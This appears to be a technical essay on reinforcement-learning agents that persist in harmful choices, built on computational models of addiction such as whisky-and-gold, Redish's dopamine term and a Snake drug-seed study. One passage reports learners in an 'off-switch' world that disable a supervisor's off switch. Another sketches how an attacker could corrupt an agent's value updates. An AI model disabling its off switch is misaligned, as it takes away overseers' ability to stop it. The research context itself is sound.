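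When the agent chose between the two buttons at random with equal probability, it needed more than 20,000 trials to discover which was better, which would take a person nearly 24 hours in the laboratory. Choosing the better button 75% of the time did not solve this problem, but repeating the previous choice 75% of the time let the agent find the better button in roughly the number of trials the students had. Runs of ten identical choices show the better button's value most clearly, and they occur about 38 times as often under this rule as with independent random choices.

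The exact number of trials depends on the learner's initial assumptions. Sims and colleagues did not build in a preference for simple rules such as "the payoff rises with the count", and they acknowledge that people who expect such rules could learn faster. Even with the information that the count mattered, the learner needed several thousand trials. Their argument is persuasive for people who have to discover the rule but weaker for people who know it, since earlier studies found that hints reduced melioration without eliminating it. As they point out, it also doesn't explain smoking, because many smokers know about the long-term harm.

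The Bayesian learner eventually gets the right answer because its model allows for the possibility that past choices matter. The single-state Q-learner can't represent that possibility, so more training doesn't help, whether it runs for 20,000 trials or 20 million. An observer who saw only the first 800 trials could easily mistake one learner for the other. To tell them apart, the observer would need to know what the agent's state contains. The paper on the Snake experiment doesn't give this detail for its Q-table.

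### Compressed states

A state can leave out information and still be good enough. Recording the last ten choices in order requires 1,024 states and 2,048 Q-values, while recording only the count n requires 11 states and 22 Q-values. The count determines both payoffs but not the next count, which also depends on whether the oldest of the ten choices, which drops out next, was long.

On average, a tenth of the count drops out on each trial. The agent therefore estimates that the benefit of a long choice fades by 10% per trial, when it really lasts for ten trials and then ends. The discounted benefit becomes γ/(1 − 0.9γ), which exceeds 3 when γ is above about 0.81. For γ between 0.76 and 0.81, compression makes the agent choose the short option when the long one is better. At γ = 0.9 it chooses correctly, but with a margin of 1.7 instead of 2.9. The count also lets the agent apply what it learns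 from one sequence to every other sequence with the same count.

Compression can do more damage when the agent changes its behaviour but keeps its old way of describing states. *Difficulty in Cessation of Undesired Habits* (Shimomura, Kato and Morita, 2020) models a person who has long followed the same steps towards a reward, such as buying alcohol or a betting ticket. The model has ten states in a row, with a reward of 1 at the end. In each earlier state, the person can go on or stay put.

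Shimomura and colleagues built their model on the *successor representation*, which describes a state by how often the agent can expect to visit each of the other states afterwards, with later visits discounted. They reduced this to a single number for each state, which measures how close the reward is, after discounting, for someone who always goes on. With γ = 0.97, that number rises from 0.76 in the first state to 1 at the reward. The agent estimates a state's value by multiplying the number by a weight w, which starts at 1 and changes with each prediction error.

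The person then tries to resist, staying put with probability 0.75 at each step. This delays the reward considerably, but the old description does not change. Each time the person stays put, the prediction error is negative, equal in size to 3% of the state's estimated value, and w falls. Moving on produces no error, because the description already accounts for it. By the time the person gives in and reaches the reward, w is below 1, so the reward is better than expected and the error is 1 − w.

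With their learning rate of 0.5, the equations give an average error at the reward of about 0.26 on the first attempt, rising to about 0.41 over repeated attempts. The positive error raises w again, and the next attempt to resist lowers it. The errors never settle at zero because a single weight can't fit all ten states under the new behaviour. When the model had a separate value for each state, or the full successor representation, continuing produced positive errors, but there was little or no error at the reward.

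Shimomura and colleagues suggest that surprise at the reward might make habits hard to break. Their model shows how this surprise could arise without a drug acting on the brain, but it doesn't show relapse. The probability of resisting is fixed, so the surprise never affects what the person does. The model also has no later penalty, so taking the reward is not a harmful option as defined here.

### Memory as a remedy

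The obvious fix for the ten-choice task is to add recent choices to the state, and even an incomplete record can be enough. If the agent remembers its last k choices, its estimates include k of the ten later gains from a long choice, so it prefers long when γ + … + γ^k exceeds 3. Older choices still affect the payoffs, but once the agent has settled and explores at random, they affect both options equally.

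| Choices remembered | Agent prefers long when γ is above |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | never |
| 4 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.76 |

Remembering three choices is never enough to make the agent prefer long, because three discounted gains of 1 add up to less than 3. With four, an agent with γ = 0.9 prefers long by only about 0.1. A margin this small could be hard to learn if rewards are noisy.

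Multi-step updates can substitute for memory. Even with a single state, a five-step update credits a long choice with four later gains and gives the same margin of 0.1 at γ = 0.9. An eleven-step update covers all ten gains and restores the full margin of 2.9, but every target then includes more of the agent's random choices.

Each additional remembered choice doubles the number of states. If the rewards depended on the last 100 choices, a complete record would need about 10^30 states, while a count of how often the agent chose one option would need 101. The designer can use a count only after working out that the rewards depend only on that count. An agent without that knowledge has to discover a useful summary from its own experience. If it mostly chooses the short-term option, it collects very little evidence about the rewards from a long run of the other option.

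## Harm that works through the agent's own later behaviour

An agent can keep choosing a harmful option when the harm comes from its own later behaviour, even if it observes its whole state, trains indefinitely and gives later rewards almost full weight. The Q-learning update assumes that the agent will take the best action at every later step, so it doesn't give an option a lower value for making the agent act badly later.

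### Q-learning and Sarsa

The standard alternative to Q-learning is Sarsa, named after the state, action, reward, next state and next action that each update uses. Its update differs from Q-learning's in a single term.

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action the agent takes in s′, even if it picked that action at random. Suppose s′ offers two actions, worth 10 and 0. Q-learning always uses 10, while Sarsa uses the value of whichever action the agent takes, which averages 9.5 at an exploration rate of 0.1 and 5.5 at 0.9. Sarsa is on-policy because it estimates the value of the agent's current behaviour, including random actions, whereas Q-learning estimates the value of acting without any random moves.

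### Whisky and gold

Leike and colleagues built a grid world in which this difference matters. The room is six cells wide and three high. The agent starts in the top row, with a flask of whisky in the next cell to the right and gold three cells beyond the whisky. Each step gives a reward of -1. Reaching the gold gives 50 and ends the episode. Drinking the whisky gives 5, once, and raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9 for the rest of the episode. In the code they released, the agent can observe that it has drunk the whisky, so the harm is not hidden.

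The straight route through the whisky takes four steps and yields 5 + 50 − 4 = 51. The detour takes six steps and yields 44. If we ignore discounting, Q-learning converges to these values, because the best actions after drinking are still three moves to the right.

A drunk agent rarely makes those three moves in a row. It goes in the direction it rates highest on only 32.5% of steps (10% by choice and 22.5% at random) and in each of the other three directions on 22.5%. The calculated average time from the whisky cell to the gold is about 32 steps instead of 3, so drinking actually yields about 22.

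Sarsa reaches this lower figure gradually. In the whisky cell, moving right is worth 47 to an agent that makes no mistakes, while the other moves are worth 45 or 46. Averaging over the drunk agent's moves gives 45.9, only slightly less than 47. But the value of every later cell falls for the same reason, and the reductions accumulate until the whisky cell is worth only about 18.

The harm depends on how random the drunk agent is:

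| Exploration rate after drinking | Average steps from whisky to gold | Actual return from drinking | Q-learning's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 51 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 47 | 51 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 42 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 22 | 51 |

If the agent explores at a rate of 0.5 after drinking, drinking still gives a higher return than a perfect detour. At a rate of 0.9, drinking is much worse than the detour, and the limit of 100 steps per episode lowers its return slightly further. An agent that explores at a rate of 0.2 while sober would get a return of about 40 from the detour, because it wanders a little and sometimes reaches the whisky by accident.

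### The experiment

Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow with the Q-learning update and, separately, with the Sarsa update. They used the same training set-up as for the boat race, including γ = 0.99 and the removal of the worst quarter of the runs, but fixed the exploration rate before drinking at 0.2. Rainbow drank the whisky and scored lower with the Q-learning update, but learned to avoid the whisky with the Sarsa update.

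The comparison is good evidence that the update rule caused the difference, because nothing else changed. Dropping the worst runs could have hidden some Sarsa agents that drank, but it can't explain why the Q-learning agents drank, since it removed their lowest scores.

Rainbow normally uses multi-step updates, but Leike and colleagues switched them off for this test. They report that with three-step returns, the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky. A three-step target for drinking includes the rewards from two moves the agent actually made while drunk, so the estimate reflects some of its stumbling. At Home, including the agent's later mistakes made multi-step updates less accurate, but here those mistakes are the harm, so the estimate needs to include them.

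### Neither impatience nor slow learning

A higher discount factor does not stop a Q-learner from drinking. The straight route, on which the agent drinks, gives more reward at once and reaches the gold sooner, so the Q-learner prefers it at every γ. At γ = 0.99 it estimates a value of 49.6 for drinking and 41.7 for the detour, but the actual discounted return from drinking is about 17. A very impatient agent would be right to drink. At γ = 0.5 the gold's discounted value at the starting position is so small that the detour is worth −0.4, while drinking gives 4 immediately and can lose at most 1 afterwards.

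More training doesn't help either. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved that if something overrides an agent's choices, tabular Q-learning still converges to the optimal values for a world without overrides, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. More training therefore only brings the estimate for drinking closer to 51. Judged by the agent's own discounted return, this is a learning failure, but unlike the slow learners in the 22-state world, the agent does not recover.

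### Cliff walking

A textbook example by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, reproduced in course material from McGill University (2026), shows the same effect without whisky. An agent walks from one bottom corner of a grid to the other, with a cliff along the edge between them. Each step gives a reward of −1, and falling gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Q-learning learns the shortest path, right along the edge, while Sarsa learns a longer path further from the cliff.

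In the usual layout of four rows and twelve columns, the edge path takes 13 steps. With an exploration rate of 0.1, the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each of 11 cells, so about a quarter of its attempts end in a fall. Including the falls, it loses nearly 50 in reward per episode on average. The path along the top row takes 17 steps and rarely leads to a fall.

If the designer gradually reduces exploration to zero, the edge path becomes the best one, and both methods learn it. Q-learning's estimates were already correct for an agent that no longer explores. The whisky is a harder case because taking that route to the gold always brings the extra randomness, and reducing exploration while the agent is sober does not change what happens after it drinks.

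However, cliff walking is a weaker model of addiction, because walking along the edge brings no immediate reward beyond a slightly shorter path, and the penalty follows a misstep at once.

### Which action gets the credit

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an agent learns off-policy or on-policy. Langlois and Everitt showed that this distinction is not enough to predict what an agent will do. They tested tabular learners in a smaller, four-by-two whisky world, where 90% of a drunk agent's moves were random and most of those led away from the gold. They also used an "off-switch" world, where a supervisor may halt the agent before it reaches a goal unless it first presses a button that disables the switch.

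| Method | Next action used in the update | Drinks whisky? | Disables off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the highest-rated one | yes | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | one drawn from the agent's policy, before any override | yes | no |
| Empirical Sarsa | the one actually carried out | no | yes |
| Evolution strategies | none; compares the total returns of whole policies | no | yes |

For each method, all ten runs that Langlois and Everitt analysed reached the same final policy. Whether the agent learns to drink the whisky depends on whether its update includes the whisky's interference with its actions. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but still drinks, because its update uses the action the agent would have taken without that interference.

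A Q-learner can also account for the whisky's effect on its later actions. In these experiments, the agent updates the value of the action it carried out. If it instead updates the value of the action it originally chose, which the whisky replaced, the stumbling becomes part of the environment, and choosing "right" leads right on only 32.5% of drunk steps. The best possible value of drinking is then about 22, so Q-learning avoids the whisky. Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only when the replacement depends solely on the policy's choice in the current state.

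The same change would make the agent take interruptions into account, which would give it a reason to disable its off switch. For their off-switch test, Leike and colleagues had modified Rainbow the opposite way, so that it learned from the action carried out and ignored interruptions. No method in the table behaves as the designers wanted in both worlds. To get both right, a designer has to decide in advance which kinds of interference the agent should take into account.

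### From a single drink to a loop

The whisky world has two limits as a model of addiction. Its designers built in the harm by having the whisky directly change the agent's exploration rate, and the whisky gives a reward only once per episode. A trained Q-learner therefore repeats the harmful choice in every new episode, but after drinking it has no incentive to return to the whisky within the same episode.

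Ordinary exploration can produce a loop without either feature. Suppose the healthy option at Home still gives 1 per step, while a harmful option gives 2.5 and leads to a ledge. On the ledge the agent can step back, which gives 0, or step off, which gives −20. Both actions return it to Home. With ε = 0.1, the agent steps off by accident on 5% of visits, so its average reward on the ledge is −1.

A harmful round therefore yields 1.5 over two steps, while two healthy steps would yield 2. Q-learning values the ledge as though the agent will always step back, so the agent prefers the harmful option at every discount factor γ and keeps returning to it, averaging a reward of about 0.76 per step. Sarsa's values favour the healthy option when γ is above 0.75, and an agent that follows them averages about 0.98 per step.

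The ledge route is harmful only because the agent explores. Without exploration, it would average a reward of 1.25 per step and be the better choice. Without discounting, the two options are equally good at an exploration rate of 0.05. Changing the Q-learner's discount factor or training time would leave the loop in place, although an observer might blame either for the repeated falls.

### Costs and remedies

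Sarsa's value estimates depend on the agent's current exploration rate. If a designer trains the agent with ε = 0.1 and then switches exploration off, the agent keeps avoiding a ledge that has become safe, because it no longer explores the option whose value it needs to relearn. In a small grid with a −100 penalty, a Sarsa agent that acts greedily 80% of the time learns a policy that the University of British Columbia's *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021) describes as safer but not optimal. Langlois and Everitt give an example in which the equations behind empirical Sarsa have no solution, because every policy the agent might settle on changes the values in a way that favours another policy.

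John (1994), in *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*, discussed Q-learning with exploration long before the whisky experiment. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, proposed learning the policy that is best given the exploration the agent will do. They showed that this amounts to solving a substitute decision problem, and that simple changes to existing algorithms are enough to do so. For epsilon-greedy exploration, a random action sometimes replaces the chosen one in the substitute problem, much like the bookkeeping change above. Their agents outperformed versions that ignored exploration, with both tables and neural networks. At the ledge, such an agent would choose the healthy option as long as it kept exploring at 0.1 and γ was above 0.75.

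G-learning also avoids the cliff, although it is off-policy. In *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015), it kept away from the edge even better than Expected Sarsa, a version of Sarsa that averages over possible next actions. Early in training, G-learning evaluates a policy that favours paths far from the cliff, and it later converges to the correct optimal values. The early policy protects an agent while it learns, but G-learning would probably not stop a fully trained agent from drinking the whisky, because the optimal values are still based on the agent walking straight to the gold.

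## Reward signals that learning cannot correct: Redish's model of addiction

In all the loops described so far, the learning rule works normally. The agent may discount future rewards heavily, lack information or make mistakes, but each update still moves its estimate towards the value implied by the latest step. Redish's *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004) changes the rule so that part of the prediction error remains however well the agent has learned to predict the reward.

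### Dopamine as a prediction error

The model rests on findings about dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, which Keiflin and Janak (2015) review in *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction*. Neurons that release dopamine fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward, such as food. Once the animal learns that a cue predicts the reward, these neurons fire in a burst at the cue and show little or no response to the reward itself. If the expected reward does not arrive, they fire less than usual. The prediction error in *temporal-difference learning*, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, follows the same pattern.

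Steinberg and colleagues (2013) showed that dopamine can drive learning as well as accompany it. They used *blocking*, a standard effect in which an animal that already knows one cue predicts a reward learns little about a second cue presented with it, because the reward is no surprise. They taught rats that a sound predicted sucrose, then added a light. If they artificially activated the rats' dopamine neurons during the expected sucrose, the rats later approached the sucrose port when they saw the light alone. Rats stimulated at other times showed the usual blocking. The artificial dopamine burst had acted as a prediction error even though the rats already expected the sucrose.

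Cocaine raises dopamine directly, and nicotine and heroin do so indirectly. Redish proposed that such drugs produce a positive prediction error even when the user fully expects the dose.

### The drug term

Redish's model estimates the values of states instead of actions. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward R, the ordinary prediction error is

δ = γ[R + V(s′)] − V(s)

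V(s) is the estimated value of state s, which changes by αδ after each step. The reward is discounted too, because the agent spends time in s before receiving it. For a step that leads to a drug, Redish uses

δ = max( γ[R + V(s′)] − V(s) + D, D )

D is the dopamine surge that the drug causes. The formula adds D to the ordinary error and keeps the result from falling below D. When D is zero, the formula as written would turn every negative error into zero, although Redish writes that it reduces to the ordinary rule. For that to be true, the floor has to apply only to steps that lead to a drug.

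To compare the two rules, suppose that α = 0.5, the next state has a value of 0 and the delay before the reward is negligible. An ordinary option gives a reward of 10, and the drug gives a reward of 5 and has D = 2.

| Use | Error, ordinary reward | Estimate, ordinary reward | Error, drug | Estimate, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 2 | 6.25 |
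| 4 | 1.25 | 9.38 | 2 | 7.25 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 9.69 | 2 | 8.25 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 9.84 | 2 | 9.25 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 9.92 | 2 | 10.25 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 9.96 | 2 | 11.25 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 9.98 | 2 | 12.25 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 9.99 | 2 | 13.25 |

After two uses, the estimate for the drug is higher than its reward. An ordinary update would now lower the estimate, but the error stays at 2 and every further use adds 1 to it. By the seventh use, the agent values the drug above an option with twice the reward.

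If the model added D without the floor, the estimate would settle at 7, where the error is 5 − 7 + 2 = 0. The agent would overvalue the drug, but only as much as if its reward were 7.

### Why a large reward is different

Bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1 limit how high a correct Q-value can be. If no reward exceeds 10 and γ = 0.9, no policy can have a discounted return above 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100. If a tabular Q-learner's estimates start below 100, they never exceed 100, because each update averages the old estimate with a target that is also at most 100. The drug's estimated value, however, passes 100 after about 100 uses and keeps rising.

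The same change to Q-learning would undo what a healthy agent has learned at Home, where the correct values at γ = 0.9 are 10 and about 7.8. Without the floor, adding D to the harmful option's error would change the agent's preference only if D exceeded 2.2, which is equivalent to raising the option's reward from 5 to more than 7.2. With the floor, any positive D is eventually enough. At α = 0.05 and D = 0.1, each use raises the estimate by at least 0.005, so it rises from 7.8 to 10 in about 440 uses. If the agent takes the harmful option only through random exploration, on 5% of its decisions, the estimate reaches 10 after about 8,800 decisions. The agent then starts choosing the option deliberately, and the estimate rises about 20 times faster.

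The addicted Q-learners in the 22-state world eventually recovered with more experience. In Redish's model, more experience instead makes a healthy agent addicted, given enough steps.

Later harm does not slow this process. Even if the state after the drug were worth −1,000, the floor would still turn the resulting negative error into a gain of αD. A penalty before the agent reaches the drug, such as a price, does affect learning, because that earlier step uses the ordinary update. But the drug's value keeps growing, so it eventually outweighs any fixed price.

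### What the model explains

In Redish's simulations, the drug had a normal reward of 1 and a surge, D, of only 0.025. The reward accounts for early use, and the small surge gradually strengthens the habit without any change in the brain's sensitivity to the drug. The agent chose between the drug and another reward with probabilities that depended on their values. It became more likely to choose the drug with experience, but a large enough alternative could still compete. Redish suggests that this competition may explain why vouchers for staying off drugs help some patients, and predicts that they work best early on.

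The model also reproduces drug users' weak response to price. As a user's estimate of the drug's value grows, the same price should deter them less, because a cost of 5 is half the value of something worth 10 but only a twentieth of the value of something worth 100. In the simulations, raising the cost by 0.1 reduced choices of the natural reward by about 15% and choices of the drug by about 8%.

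Redish contrasted this model with *rational addiction*, an economic theory by Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy in which users maximize their own discounted benefit, so their addiction corresponds to an optimal loop. In 2004 Redish argued that this theory predicts the same response to price for drugs as for natural rewards. But in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021), Redish wrote that the two models share a growing insensitivity to price, so this insensitivity is weak evidence for choosing between them.

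Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values in the brain grow without limit. He tried a version in which each dose reduces the effect of all rewards and drug surges by 1%. The drug surges then add up to at most about 100 times the first one, so all values stay finite. This version behaved much like the original, probably in part because the competing rewards shrink along with the drug surges.

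Relapse is harder for the model to explain. If both the drug's reward and its surge disappear, ordinary updates resume, and the estimate in the worked example would fall from 13.25 to about 0.01 in ten tries. Redish acknowledges that this simple decay does not explain well how animals return to old habits after seeming to unlearn them.

### Do drug cues show blocking?

If a drug always produces a positive prediction error, even a dose that is worse than expected should raise the value of whatever led to it. A new cue should also gain value when another cue already predicts the drug, so drug cues should not show blocking.

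Redish recounts that the first experiments contradicted both predictions. Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the doses from the other. Under Redish's rule, the remaining lever should have gained value with every dose, while a rat that learned from the shortfall would value it less. The data did not fit Redish's model. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) found that blocking occurred even when the outcome was a drug.

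Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, got a different result. They assigned 134 rats to food or nicotine. For ten daily sessions, the rats experienced the reward and a cue, either paired or unpaired. In four more sessions, the reward came with that cue and a new one together. The researchers then measured how rewarding the cues had become by the share of lever presses made on the active lever. With food, this share was 0.59 for a new cue that should have been blocked and 0.69 for one that should not have been, a significant difference. With nicotine, the difference was not significant, and they concluded that nicotine resists blocking.

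That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. A significant effect with food and a non-significant one with nicotine do not show that the two rewards differ, because the two effects were not tested directly against each other. The food effect was also moderate, a little over half a standard deviation, so a similar effect could easily be missed in a small group. Redish gives a different account of the result, in which most of the rats showed normal blocking with nicotine and only those that responded strongly to the drug did not.

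He uses this version to defend the model. In most experiments, only a small proportion of animals keep seeking a drug when the drawbacks become severe, so the averages in earlier tests may have included animals that took drugs without being addicted. *Disordered gambling* (Clark, 2014) cites a finding that fits this defence. When rats can choose between cocaine and a sweet solution, only about 10% reliably choose cocaine, and even chronic users often prefer the sweet solution.

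The defence is plausible, but it changes the theory. Under the 2004 equations, any rat with a positive D should eventually overvalue the drug, whereas the revised claim is that the error is uncorrectable only in susceptible animals. To test this properly, experimenters would have to identify those animals by some other measure, such as choosing cocaine over a sweet solution, and then check whether blocking fails in them. Redish wrote in 2021 that it was still unknown whether the rats that choose cocaine are the ones in which blocking fails.

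### What dopamine recordings show

The evidence from dopamine is more favourable. Redish predicted that experienced users would show two dopamine surges, one at the cue and one at the drug, whereas a fully expected natural reward causes a surge only at the cue. Researchers have since observed both surges in rats, although Aragona and colleagues (2009) found them in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. Keiflin and Janak report that the response to food fades as the animal learns to expect it, while the response to cocaine persists even when the animal predicts the drug well. According to Clark, tests in humans have been less clear.

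Redish's account requires a persistent dopamine surge, but such a surge does not establish the account. The increase after cocaine is delayed and long-lasting, and its timing does not closely match particular events, whereas the model applies its error to one identifiable step. When Keiflin and Janak wrote their review, nobody had directly tested whether dopamine errors cause learning about drugs, as Steinberg's experiment had shown they do for sucrose.

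Drug use may alter prediction errors in other ways. Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in rats that had given themselves cocaine. When an expected reward failed to arrive, the neurons did not reduce their firing as they normally would. A learner with weakened negative errors would be slow to correct an estimate that is too high, even without a drug surge. In humans, a study in *Neuron* (abstract in Neuroscience News' *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System*) found that people with cocaine addiction had weaker neural encoding of prediction errors. This counts against the idea that addiction inflates prediction errors for all rewards, but Redish's D concerns the response to the drug itself, which could persist while responses to other rewards weaken.

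### Homeostatic models

*Homeostatic* models are based on the body's tendency to keep its internal state near a set point. In a model by Tsibulsky and Norman (1999), which Redish describes, a rat presses a lever whenever the cocaine in its body falls below a certain level. This explains why rats press at different rates for different doses, but not what happens when their access to the drug changes, so Keramati and colleagues (2017) added learning. In both models, another dose is worth less to an animal that is already at its set point, so the drug's value does not grow without limit.

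*A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009), by Dezfouli and colleagues, combines this idea with Redish's. It uses average-reward learning, and long-term drug use abnormally raises the baseline that the agent subtracts from each reward. Metin and Sengor (2012), in *From Occasional Choices to Inevitable Musts*, explain that the drug's estimated value stops growing once the raised baseline makes the prediction error negative. In the worked example above, a baseline of 2 would cancel the drug's minimum error of 2. The agent would then learn nothing about a second cue, so this model predicts blocking for cocaine. It therefore fits the results of Panlilio and colleagues better than Redish's model does, and it still reproduces drug seeking under punishment.

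In *opponent-process* models, a dose brings pleasure followed by a low. With repeated use, the pleasure weakens and the low deepens. Another dose then relieves a low that earlier doses caused. A Q-learner could fall into such a loop with an ordinary update, particularly if its state did not record how much of the drug it had already taken.

### Several levels of control

Rats can value the same drug differently in different tests. They will work harder for cocaine than for saccharin when the number of lever presses required per dose keeps rising, yet most of the same rats choose saccharin when both are on offer. Redish attributes the difference to habit in the first test and planning in the second. People who keep using a drug that they say they want to give up show a similar conflict.

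Keramati and Gutkin (2013) modelled this with a hierarchy. The top level chooses abstract plans, such as getting coffee, and lower levels choose the actions that carry them out. Each level learns partly from the value estimates of the level above, and the drug adds a bias D to the prediction error at each level. Without discounting, each level's estimate of the drug's value settles roughly D higher than the estimate one level up. With three levels and D = 3, the lowest level's estimate is about 6 higher than the top level's, so a person could judge the drug a poor choice and still take it.

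Palod, Baths and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, added discounting. One action at the top level takes several steps at lower levels, so using the same discount factor everywhere would give even food different values at different levels. They corrected for this by discounting less per step at the lower levels. If γ is 0.9 at the top and each action splits into two at the level below, the next two levels use about 0.95 and 0.97.

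Palod and colleagues had agents choose between food with a reward of 15 and a drug with the same reward that led to a punishment of 10, with D = 3. They put one level at a time in control and averaged the results over ten runs of 1,500 episodes. Drug seeking was higher when a lower level was in control, and it increased at every level as γ fell from 1 to 0.8 and 0.6.

Some of that increase comes from ordinary discounting. If the punishment comes one step after the drug, the drug is worth 10γ less than the food at the moment of reward, a gap of 10 without discounting but only 6 at γ = 0.6. Discounting alone would never make the drug the better choice here, but it shrinks the gap that the drug's bias has to overcome. The simulation therefore combines discounting with a biased reward signal, two of the causes that this question requires us to separate. Palod and colleagues had not yet compared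 its behaviour with data from people with addictions.

These hierarchical models also drop Redish's floor, so their errors settle at zero and their estimates stay finite but wrong. At any single level, the bias is equivalent to a larger reward, so only the disagreement between levels shows that something other than reward has affected the estimates.

### Addiction without a drug

Gambling disorder is a problem for any theory that depends on a drug's chemical effects. Clark describes how Redish and colleagues extended the model in 2007 to cover it. Wins raise the value of gambling in the usual way, but after a loss, the gambler may decide that the situation was different from the winning one. A Q-learning agent that did this would record the loss in a new Q-table entry and leave the old, high estimate unchanged. An early win could then have a lasting effect. In one study that Clark cites,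 26% of people with gambling disorder recalled a major win the first time they gambled, averaging $620. But people's memories of their first bets may be unreliable, and showing that early wins matter would require a comparison with gamblers who never developed a problem.

Redish later came to see addiction as a symptom with many possible causes, including altered dopamine, steep discounting, false beliefs and overlearned habits. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* goes further, arguing that models built on dopamine errors may fundamentally fail to match how people experience addiction. That criticism applies more to psychiatry than to Q-learning, because an engineer can inspect the Q-learning update directly.

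### Uncorrectable errors in an artificial agent

An artificial agent has no dopamine, but a fault or an attacker could give its update the same property. Faulty code might add a bonus to the prediction error after subtracting the old estimate, and then prevent the total from falling below that bonus. An attacker might raise a stored Q-value slightly each time the agent takes a particular action. A bug that discards negative errors would be milder, because the estimate would stay within the normal limits. But it would still climb towards the value of the best outcome so far, and no number of bad outcomes would lower it.

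A high reward from the environment does not have these effects, even if someone has tampered with it. If an attacker adds 100 to the reward for an action, the agent's value estimate still catches up, and the resulting loop may be optimal for the corrupted reward. The same applies to an extra reward for eating a drug seed in Snake, although Behzadan and colleagues cite Redish's model. To imitate the drug term, an environment would have to give more reward than the agent expected every time, which would require ever larger rewards.

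An engineer can tell the cases apart by logging the prediction error for the suspect action. In a stable task, the error for a large reward averages about zero once the agent has learned it, while a faulty update keeps the error positive. The engineer can also remove the reward. This ended the loop on Prasad's drug tile, but if the fault is in the update and the action itself triggers it, the action's estimated value will keep rising even without the reward.

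## The Snake experiment with a drug seed

The most direct study of addiction in Q-learning agents is by Behzadan and colleagues, who added a "drug" to the game of Snake and asked when an agent would come to prefer it to healthy food. They cite Redish's model but give their agents an ordinary large reward. The experiment grew out of a broader proposal made six months earlier in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, where Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) suggested treating failures of AI systems as psychological disorders. They called for a catalogue of experimentally verified cases, modelled on psychiatry's diagnostic manual, and named addiction in reinforcement learners as a candidate.

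### The game

In Snake, the player steers a constantly moving snake around a grid. Eating a seed makes the snake longer, and running into a wall or its own body ends the game. Behzadan and colleagues used an eight-by-eight grid and a snake that starts four cells long. The grid always contains a healthy seed and a drug seed, each in a random position. The healthy seed gives a reward of 20 and adds one cell to the snake. The drug seed gives k times that reward and adds u cells. Every other step gives a reward of 0, including the step on which the snake dies.

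The drug seed carries no explicit penalty, but it lengthens the snake's body, which leaves less room to move and may not cause a collision until much later. The agents used a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, so a reward lost 20 steps from now counts for only about 12% of its full value.

A perfect player that ate only healthy seeds would fill the 60 free cells and earn 1,200. If the drug adds many cells to the snake for a modest reward, each drug eaten takes up space that healthy seeds could have filled for more reward.

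### How the two conditions arise

Behzadan and colleagues consider a snake with the drug directly in front of it. Let V(drug) be the value of the state after eating the drug and V(seed) the value of the state after doing something else. The two Q-values are then

Q(eat the drug) = 20k + γV(drug)

Q(anything else) = 20 + γV(seed)

Their two inequalities for addiction require V(drug) to be below V(seed) and the first Q-value to be above the second. To express the first requirement, they write V(drug) as V(seed)/l, where l is a number above 1. Substituting this into the comparison of Q-values and rearranging gives

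20(k − 1) / (γ(1 − 1/l)) > V(seed)

The number l is unknown, so they look for a condition that guarantees addiction whatever its value. The left side is smallest when l is very large, which means that the drug wipes out nearly all later reward. It then approaches 20(k − 1)/γ. For the right side they use the highest score in the game, 20(n² − L₀), where n is the width of the grid and L₀ the snake's starting length. The result, which we can call the *reward condition*, is

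(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

They also need V(drug) to be lower than V(seed), and for this they compare two ways of filling the board. Drugs alone would fill it after (n² − L₀)/u meals worth 20k each, and seeds alone after n² − L₀ meals worth 20 each. Seeds earn more in total if

k/u < 1

This is the *growth condition*. A drug worth six seeds, for example, must add more than six cells.

### What the derivation assumes

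The algebra is correct, but some of its premises do not fit the game. The formula for "anything else" includes a reward of 20, as though every other move led to a healthy seed. The grid holds only one healthy seed, so at most one other move can reach it. If that seed is equally likely to be in any free cell, a short snake that has reached the drug will also have the seed within one move only about 3% of the time. Usually the alternative to the drug gives no immediate reward. Correcting this premise lowers the required k only from 55 to 54, but it greatly changes the choice a snake faces in the game.

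A more serious problem is that the bound on V(seed), 60 seeds, is an undiscounted score, while the Q-values are discounted. Even a snake that ate a seed on every step would have a discounted return of at most 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200, or ten seeds. Two random cells on this grid are about five steps apart, so a typical snake would eat a seed about every five steps, for a discounted return of about 32, or 1.6 seeds. The table shows how much this changes the required drug reward, keeping the paper's assumption that the alternative gives a seed at once.

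| Assumed healthy future | Value, in seeds | Drug guaranteed to win if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seeds, no discounting | 60 | 55 |
| A seed on every step, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| A seed every five steps, γ = 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

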